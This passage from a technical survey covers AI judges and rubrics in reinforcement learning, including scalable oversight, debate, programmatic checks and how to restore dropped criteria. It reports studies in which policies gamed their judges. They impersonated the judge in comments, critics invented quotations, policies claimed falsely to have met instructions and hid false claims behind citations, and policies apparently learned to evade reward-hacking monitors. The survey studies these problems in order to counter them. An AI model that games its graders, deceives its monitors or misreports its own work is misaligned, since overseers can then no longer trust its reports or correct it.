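*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes outcomes by their features, because people rarely hold beliefs about entire sequences of events. The evaluator assigns a value to each feature and holds a belief about the degree to which it is present. In an early experiment that the paper cites, people watching a video approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. A developer who knew that the viewers believed the hand was grasping the ball could attribute their approval to grasping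 instead of hovering. Feedback determines the true objective if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator perceives in some observation. Lang and Forré show that an approximate model of the evaluator's beliefs can sometimes replace the exact one. They propose using foundation models to build the approximate model, but the work is theoretical.

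Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs would help less with rubrics, which already state what each feature is worth. The judge still has to determine whether each feature is present. Even if the correction recovered the objective perfectly, some system that sees more than the evaluator did would have to apply it to each response, so a better-informed judge would still be needed.

### Whether the gap grows as policies improve

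The claim that a fixed judge can assess less and less of what matters needs evidence, but GRPO gives one reason to expect it. Under GRPO, criteria that every response in a group meets don't affect training, so the differences that still do are increasingly likely to concern things the judge assesses badly.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind observed a frozen judge getting worse during training. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the policy, to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each final answer was right. They used the known answers only to measure progress. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. As training went on, the reward kept rising, but the policy's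 accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. The policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a judge might keep up with a policy that solves problems better than it can. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found some support for this. Their models solved 60 to 74% of coding and logic problems but correctly classified 76 to 91% of proposed answers as right or wrong. These figures overstate the advantage, because random guessing would classify about half of the answers correctly and solve almost none of the problems. Kenton and colleagues also point out that even after noticing a flaw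 in the reasoning, a judge may still have to solve the problem to know whether the final answer is wrong. Easier checking can therefore delay the point at which a judge can no longer keep up with the policy, but it did not prevent this in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues.

### Fitting the criteria to the judge

An experiment with automatically written rubrics shows the narrowing that the argument predicts. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a model to write rubrics while keeping the judge fixed. They rewarded the model when its rubric led the judge to score the preferred response above the rejected one. On instruction-following prompts, the share of experts' criteria that also appeared in the model's rubrics fell from 47.2% to 39.2%. General qualities like accuracy replaced explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. The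 judge picked the preferred response about as often as before (62.1% compared with 61.0%).

However, the narrower rubrics did no visible harm to the policies that Liu and Wang trained on them. With one training algorithm, the average test score was 57.4% for the narrower rubrics and 57.9% for the broader ones. With GRPO, it was 57.4% for the narrower rubrics and 56.6% for the broader ones. The tests may have missed what the narrower rubrics left out, but the result is a reason not to assume that every loss of coverage makes a policy worse.

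If the judge gives an overall verdict, a quality that no criterion names could still affect the reward. The best version in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues used a single overall rating, and Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, advise against rubrics for behaviour that is "genuinely holistic". But an overall verdict can also reflect qualities that the designers do not want to reward. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the policy exploited the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it judged one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

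### Reference material that the policy cannot see

A judge that lacks evidence or knowledge can sometimes get it from a document. Bhattarai and colleagues generated about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, received both the question and the passage. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question, so it could not earn credit by copying the passage.

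The policy's average score on held-out questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, while ordinary supervised training on questions and answers from the same documents reached 41.8%. However, the same judge supplied the training reward and the final scores, there was only one training run, and no people checked the verdicts. The policy also improved from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond, which does not depend on a judge, although the original model scored no better than chance on those four-option questions. Bhattarai and colleagues did not train a comparison policy with a judge that lacked the passage, so the passage's contribution is unknown. Goel and colleagues did make this kind of comparison for the smaller policy in their research-planning work, where a reference solution added less than two percentage points.

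The policy should sometimes receive the same material as the judge. If the judge receives the medical record to check "fits the patient's circumstances", the policy should receive it too, because it cannot tailor its advice to a kidney condition missing from its input.

Extra material can also make a judge worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a grader on responses that discussed a question about an image but never gave a final answer. The grader wrongly gave credit on 11.5% of criteria when it could not see the image or the target values that a program would check. The rate was 14.1% with access to the image and 15.7% with access to the target values. Yu and colleagues suggest that the grader filled in the missing answer from what it could see. A judge with an answer key should therefore be tested on responses that omit the answer.

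### Programs that check part of the rubric

Programs can check the criteria on which a judge makes avoidable mistakes. Yu and colleagues at Huawei use a language model to extract the relevant value from a response when a program can check the criterion, and the program then compares that value with the target. A language model judges the remaining criteria. They assigned about 61% of the criteria in their grader's training data to programs. Unlike IFEval, their method also keeps the other 39%. In the medical rubric, the model could extract "500 mg twice a day" for a program to compare with the correct dose, and the judge would still assess the ban on false claims.

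Yu and colleagues do not let the model turn a complex judgement into a yes-or-no value and pass that to a program, because this would only make the model's opinion look like a check. When they removed the programs altogether, the grader was about as accurate on ordinary responses (95.3% compared with 95.0%), so testing only those responses would have suggested that the programs made no difference. But the grader's false positive rate rose from 18.0% to 21.2% on responses written to fool it, and from 11.5% to 15.1% on responses without a final answer.

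Policies trained with this method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than policies rewarded only for correct final answers. The method also changed how criteria combine into a reward, so the programs may account for only part of the gain.

Liu and Wang let the judge write its own programs. It decides which criteria need a calculation, runs Python to count words, check a format or do arithmetic, and judges the rest by reading. One prompt asked for a response with at least 15 uses of the letter *p*. One response had 16 and the other 13. Liu and Wang's judge counted the letters and preferred the first response in all six runs, while an earlier judge, Rubric-ARM, read both responses and preferred the second in all six.

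Rubric-ARM's weakness also affected training. After GRPO training with it, 56 of a policy's 541 answers on IFEval explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions, compared with 1 before training. The share of prompts on which the policy followed all the instructions fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Training with the Python-using judge instead raised this share to 76.0%, and at most two answers made such a claim. Claiming to have kept within a word limit does not change the word count that a program returns. But the lack of tools does not fully explain the failure, because a policy trained with Rubric-RM, which also has no tools, improved to 75.0% and made one such claim.

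Python helps with criteria that can be checked by calculation. It can count the words in a medical answer, but the judge still has to decide how many the patient needs. Python also cannot establish whether a drug is safe to take with alcohol, and Liu and Wang's judge has no search tool to look it up.

### Critique and debate

A judge that misses a flaw may recognise it once somebody points it out. Elasky and colleagues tested this by having a strong model answer a coding or logic problem and a second copy of that model, the critic, agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the first model defended its answer and there was no critic.

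The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1. The last two columns give the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer itself instead of summarising the models' output.

| Answering model and critic | Judge | Gain in macro-F1, in points | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
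| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge alone at classifying answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairings where it failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. Five pairings are too few to show which condition matters more. Where debate worked, it lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points, and nearly all the benefit came from the first critique.

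Unlike Elasky and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues trained a policy on the judge's verdicts. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that accepted its answer, and the critic's reward was the share that rejected it. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. More importantly, its accuracy stayed near the peak, so stopping training at the right moment matters less.

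The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. They think critics will probably exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply recovered nearly all the accuracy lost by weakening the judge. Replies can therefore help in training, even though they added little to the one-off verdicts that Elasky and colleagues studied.

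It is less clear that debate helps automated judges on other kinds of question. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, which is still only modestly better than guessing between two options. Hearing from a single adviser did not help them. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Other model judges mostly showed no comparable gain.

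These experiments all used questions with definite answers, and none tested whether a critic helps a judge apply a rubric. Critique seems most promising for criteria where the judge could confirm a mistake but lacks the skill to find it. In the medical example, a critic might object that response A wrongly calls a drug safe with alcohol. A judge without medical knowledge would have to look this up, so it would probably need a reference text as well as the critique. Critique cannot settle what an ambiguous criterion means, but it may show that two readings are possible.

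*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses critiques to teach a policy to revise its answers, and keeps a critique only if it is relevant and useful and the revised answer is correct. This filters out misleading critiques, but it requires a way to check answers, which a developer lacks for a criterion the judge cannot assess.

### Cost and missing evidence

Better judging can take a lot of computation and training time. Each training step in Bhattarai and colleagues' experiment produced 2,048 responses, and the judge could receive up to 50,000 characters of source text with each one. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, debate took longer to reach its best accuracy, partly because half of each batch went to training the critic.

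But a better judge need not be bigger. Liu and Wang's judge and rubric writer have only 4 billion parameters each, and together they picked the preferred response 68 to 69% of the time on average over 11 tests. The best judge with 32 billion parameters averaged 65.8%, though judges of that size did better on several of the tests. Yu and colleagues trained their grader on verdicts from stronger models, which raised its agreement with those models from 71.7% to 95.0% of criteria. This training happens only once, before the policy's training begins. Developers can also reserve the most demanding checks for the criteria that need them, by using a program for the dose, a small judge for the emergency warning and a judge with reference material for false claims.

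For some criteria, no judge can get the evidence. Whether advice fits a patient may depend on an undiagnosed condition. In the installation example, a more capable evaluator reading the same log still could not tell whether a successful assistant had suppressed errors. Developers can sometimes create the missing evidence, for example by recording errors somewhere the assistant cannot suppress them. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few evaluations of everything that happened with many partial ones that use fewer resources. They also suggest querying the policy for the information it has, but getting trustworthy answers is an unsolved problem.

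If none of this works, the judge's verdicts carry no information about whether a response meets the criterion. Dropping the criterion is then the better choice, even for a developer who accepts the rest of the argument.

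## Recording dropped criteria and restoring them later

A developer who drops a criterion because no judge can apply it may find one that can a few months later. Restoring the criterion could then mean any of three things. Putting its text back in the rubric takes a minute if somebody kept it. Giving it weight in the reward again requires a judge that can apply it. Getting the policy to behave as the criterion requires takes more training, which can fail even when the text and the weight are back.

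Suppose developers return "contains no false claims" to the medical rubric with its old weight of 4, but by then every response the policy writes contains a false claim. Every response fails the criterion, so it has no effect under GRPO. It would also have no effect if every response passed, which can happen when a policy keeps up a behaviour after developers stop rewarding it.

### What a record needs to hold

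*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions that anyone who uses a language model as a judge should answer in writing. Several of the questions would reveal a dropped criterion. They cover what the criteria miss (question 17), whether anyone changed the criteria after tuning the judge (26), when the developers stopped making changes (27), what limitations the evaluation has, including any exclusions (41), and how its owners plan to maintain or retire it (42). Chehbouni and colleagues also argue that the goal of an evaluation, rather than the judge's capabilities, should determine its design, though they accept that a pilot study may show that some criteria need revising.

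A developer could answer all of these questions truthfully without recording enough to restore the criterion. For example, "We removed three criteria that the judge applied badly" answers question 26 but omits their wording and weights. The table therefore adds fields that *LLJ Cards* lacks. Its entry is for the medical rubric, and the figures are invented.

| Field | Basis | Entry |
|---|---|---|
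| Original wording | Question 13 | "Contains no false claims" |
| Reason for removal | Questions 17 and 26 | The judge knows too little medicine to recognise false claims. Two doctors agree on the verdicts, so the wording is not at fault |
| Judge's measured failure | Questions 24 and 25 | Doctors marked 200 responses. The judge passed 36 of the 40 without false claims and 64 of the 160 with them |
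| Weight lost | Added here | 4 of 15 points (27%). The criteria on length and circumstances went at the same time, so coverage is 53% |
| Substitute | Question 26, in part | None. The developers rejected "cites a source that supports each claim" because 70 of the 160 responses with false claims met it |
| Saved policy | Added here | A copy from just before the removal |
| Monitoring | Question 42, in part | Doctors check 200 responses every 100 training steps |
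| Test for restoring it | Added here | A judge with a drug reference passes at least 85% of responses without false claims and at most 10% of those with them |
| Form on return | Added here | A graded score, if nearly every response contains a false claim |

The entry counts good and bad responses separately, because the judge's overall 66% agreement with the doctors doesn't show how lenient it is. The entry also needs the total points beside the criterion's weight, because adding its 4 points back to the remaining 8 would make it 33% of the reward instead of the original 27%. The test should use new responses from the current policy, which may have learned to write in ways that fool the judge. Designers may also have changed their minds about the wording, as the work on criteria drift suggests, so any new version should go next to the old one instead of replacing it.

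Chehbouni and colleagues write that people who use automated judges often test their models and prompts "informally and without consistent documentation", though they give no figures. Some published work does keep partial records. OpenAI gives its reasons for excluding 12 *GDPval* tasks from automated grading, and *PaperBench* keeps its full rubrics alongside the cheaper version.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) published a more detailed log in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. It lists the wording of each penalty they added for bad habits during training and the step at which it took effect. A penalty lapsed once none of a step's sampled responses triggered it. A penalty for overlong stories took effect at step 25, lapsed, and had to be restored at step 45. These penalties supplemented a learned reward model, and none was removed because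 a judge could not assess it, but the example shows why it is worth keeping a record of retired criteria.

### Watching a criterion without rewarding it

Somebody has to notice when a dropped criterion starts to matter again, and the theorem on updating the objective assumes that somebody will. The most direct method is a human spot check, which can detect smaller changes with a larger sample. Suppose 80% of responses contained a false claim at the last check and 90% do now. With 100 responses in each check, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so the rise could be chance. With 200, the margin is about 7 points, which is smaller than the rise.

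A more expensive judge can check a sample of responses without adding much to the cost of judging. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, calculate that a GRPO run with 16 responses per prompt and five passes through 12,519 medical prompts takes about a million judge calls. Grading 200 responses every 50 steps of that 490-step run would add about 2,000 calls. Even at 100 times the price per call, this would raise the cost of judging by about 20%.

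A rubric-free comparison can reveal harm that no criterion covers, as it did for the medical policy that a panel of judges preferred only when they used the rubric. The comparison does not show which criterion caused the harm, so it is best used to prompt closer checks.

A measure stays informative for longer when it is kept out of the reward, because the policy isn't rewarded for exploiting its flaws. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward was still rising at step 1,302 while the policy's accuracy fell. The drop was visible only in accuracy on held-out questions.

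Training on a measure can make it unreliable even when the policy behaves well. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) used several reward-hacking monitors as direct penalties in the training objective. By step 720, all of them failed to flag known examples of hacking at their original thresholds, including in runs where the policy rarely hacked. The policy may have learned to evade the monitors, or training may have shifted the internal signals they relied on. Recalibration might have helped, but the experiments did not test it. Using monitors to adjust the reward worked better, and two of the monitors used this way held hacking near zero in all three runs. A measure can therefore be useful in training, but the developer then needs a different one to check the results.

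Keeping a measure out of the reward also does little good if developers use it to choose policies. Suppose a developer has 20 saved policies that each make false claims in 80% of responses, and picks the one that does best on a check of 100 responses. Through luck alone, the chosen policy will appear to make false claims in only about 73% of responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends a final set of cases that developers have not used for such choices. It adds that new cases do not expose a shortcut that fools the judge on every case, which is a reason to take the more expensive judge from a different model family.

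### Adding criteria as the policy changes

Some training methods already expand the rubric as the policy changes, and developers could restore old criteria in the same way. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with criteria written by people. At each step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses to a prompt, with each pair containing one response from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It turns differences that the rubric misses into new criteria, about eight per prompt. In one example, the original rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide only requires the response to mention that limewater turns milky, so a response loses no points for including irrelevant chemistry. If responses start to do this, a new criterion can penalise it.

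Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval was 46.4% with the human-written criteria alone and 55.0% with the added criteria. After a correction for length, the gain was much smaller, from 28.0% to 30.4%, compared with 28.2% for the untrained model, so much of the raw improvement may come from longer answers.

The paper also proves a bound on how far missing criteria can distort a training update:

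$$\lVert g_U - g_R\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the update under the full rubric and $g_R$ is the update under the short one. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's response probabilities are to its parameters, and $\lVert w_I\rVert_1$ is the total missing weight. In the medical rubric, the missing weight is 7 after the developers drop three criteria and falls to 3 when they restore the ban on false claims.

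The bound assumes that the judge applies every remaining criterion correctly. An intermediate step in the proof uses the standard deviation of the missing part of the reward, so it can be used to compare omitting a criterion with restoring it with a poor judge. Suppose only the ban on false claims is missing and a fifth of responses meet it. Omitting it contributes 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 to the bound. Restoring it with the judge in the record contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2.0, where 0.5 is the standard deviation of that judge's errors. A judge that barely passed the restoration test would contribute about 1.3. These figures describe the worst case, in which the errors correlate with something the policy can change. If the errors were random, even the poor judge could help.

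In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used changing rubrics to train an agent that searches the web and writes reports with citations. Before training, a language model wrote criteria for each question from search results, and these stayed in place throughout. At every training step, the model compared the agent's responses and added new criteria, including penalties for tricks such as copying sources word for word to make citations look precise. The method then removed any added criterion on which all the responses scored the same, and kept those with the widest spread of scores. Without the changing criteria, the average score was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on.

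The rule about spread is risky when a judge applies a criterion badly. A judge that decided by tossing a coin would produce about as much spread as possible, so the rule could favour the criteria with the least reliable verdicts. Neither method checks that the judge can apply a new criterion before it affects the reward. A restored criterion should first pass the test in its record.

### Criteria that every response passes or fails

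*RuACT* (2026) measured how often a criterion gives every response in a group the same score. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with GRPO and recorded 122,768 observations, each applying one criterion to a group of eight responses. All eight failed in 25.19% of observations and passed in 35.69%. Together, these 60.88% of observations gave the policy nothing to learn from, and larger weights would not have helped.

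These criteria were inactive because the verdicts were identical, but the judge may still have been able to grade them. Even a perfect judge gives identical verdicts when the policy always or never meets a criterion. A lenient judge can also make it look as if every response meets a criterion. In the earlier example of a policy that learned to hide false claims behind citations, 82% of responses passed although only 20% deserved to. At that rate, all the responses in a group of eight would pass about one time in five. A developer can tell the two cases apart by having someone read a few of the responses.

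The model could often meet criteria that all eight responses had failed, but it rarely did so unless the prompt stated them. On 100 such criteria, new responses succeeded 1.13% of the time. The success rate rose to 91.25% when the prompt stated the criterion, but only to 3.38% when it gave generic instructions. Sampling 64 more responses produced a success for only 21% of the failed criteria.

*RuACT* uses this in training. It shows up to three failed criteria to a frozen copy of the policy, and trains the policy to match the copy's word choices without seeing the criteria itself. It does so only if a response written with the criteria in view earns a higher reward than every ordinary response in the group. When all the responses pass a criterion, the method writes narrower criteria that distinguish the responses and split the original's weight. After 200 steps, the policy met 42.86% of 931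 initially failed criteria at least once in eight attempts, compared with 35.02% under ordinary GRPO. Its HealthBench score was 40.1%, compared with 37.6%.

This could help when no response meets a restored criterion any more, provided the judge can now apply it. If the judge still cannot, its verdicts are weak evidence of whether the policy has improved, and the comparison of rewards can accept bad guidance. Stating a criterion in the prompt also cannot give a model knowledge it lacks. It may lead a model to mention a kidney condition, but a model that has learned a false claim about a drug will probably repeat it.

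### Training on a criterion without a judge

The self-distillation method of Rezaei and colleagues uses no judge during training. The policy writes one response from the prompt alone. A frozen copy of the original model, given both the prompt and the rubric, computes its own probabilities for each next word of that response. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the copy's, so the policy learns to write as the original model would if given the rubric.

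Across four models, self-distillation raised scores on medical tests by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 5.9 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as judge. In science, the gains were 4.9 and 4.5 points. These differences are too small to show that either method is better. A better judge can give GRPO the advantage. When GPT-OSS-120B judged the GRPO run for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO reached 39.2% on science prompts, compared with 35.9% for self-distillation. The two methods were level on medical prompts.

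The method may suit criteria that no judge can apply, because training requires no grading. But it can only teach what the original model already does when it sees the criterion. Showing the models a whole rubric raised their scores by 31 to 46 points, and training recovered roughly a fifth of that gain in medicine and a ninth in science. Before training on a single dropped criterion, developers could measure the possible gain by asking experts to compare responses written with and without the criterion in the prompt. For example, if doctors find as many false claims either way, the method has no improvement to distil.

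An audit of responses to 300 HealthBench prompts measured how accuracy changed in the medical runs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GPT-5.4 listed the checkable claims in each response and marked the false ones.

| Policy | Claims per response | Share false | False claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8 | 30.5% | 4.8 |
| After GRPO | 38.4 | 45.1% | 17.3 |
| After self-distillation | 25.8 | 35.1% | 9.1 |

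Self-distillation did less damage than GRPO, but it still nearly doubled the number of false claims per response. GPT-5.4 relied on its own medical knowledge, without a web search, so the exact rates are uncertain.

When the average response contains 17 false claims, developers who restore a ban on them need to use a graded score. They could score the share of claims that are false or the number of false claims, but a policy can lower the share by adding trivial true statements and lower the number by saying very little.

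### Whether a late return undoes the damage

Baldo and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this in their work on evolving penalties. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps to write counselling replies and, separately, short stories. The main reward came from models of human preferences. Every five steps, another language model read 32 responses and could propose one penalty for a bad habit that high-scoring responses shared.

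Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, the share grew the same way until one of the penalties covered this habit. Some habits became much rarer once penalized. The less frequent ones disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end. Late in training, the average score on a 1-to-6 counselling benchmark was 3.84 with penalties and 3.39 without. For stories, the average was 60.8 out of 100 with penalties and 56.0 without.

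A penalty added late can therefore suppress a habit that the policy has already learned. But these penalties were usually added soon after the habit became visible, so they may have prevented more damage than they repaired. A policy can also stop opening replies with "Okay" more easily than it can relearn how to avoid false claims. Correcting known faults also did not protect against new ones. When Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs that illustrated the habits, the policy exploited the retrained model in mostly different ways.

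A policy may keep a learned behaviour for some time after the reward for it is removed. Shao and colleagues split one training run at step 650 and switched off the reward for citations in one branch. At step 1,300, the branch without the reward scored 86.7 on a benchmark that grades citations along with other qualities, and the other scored 86.4. The remaining criteria may also have encouraged citing evidence, so this does not prove that the habit lasted on its own. But British family practices recorded less advice as soon as payment for it ended. Still, a developer who can afford expert verdicts for only part of a run might do better to use them early.

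Instead of making a late correction, a developer can train a new policy from scratch with the restored criterion. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* found that its corrected rewards also worked for new policies trained this way, but it recommends training them for the same number of steps as the policy used during the correction. For Fan and Yoon, training from scratch with the final rubric produced a weaker policy than gradually revising the rubric had. A developer who kept a copy of the policy from before the removal can try both approaches and have experts compare the results.
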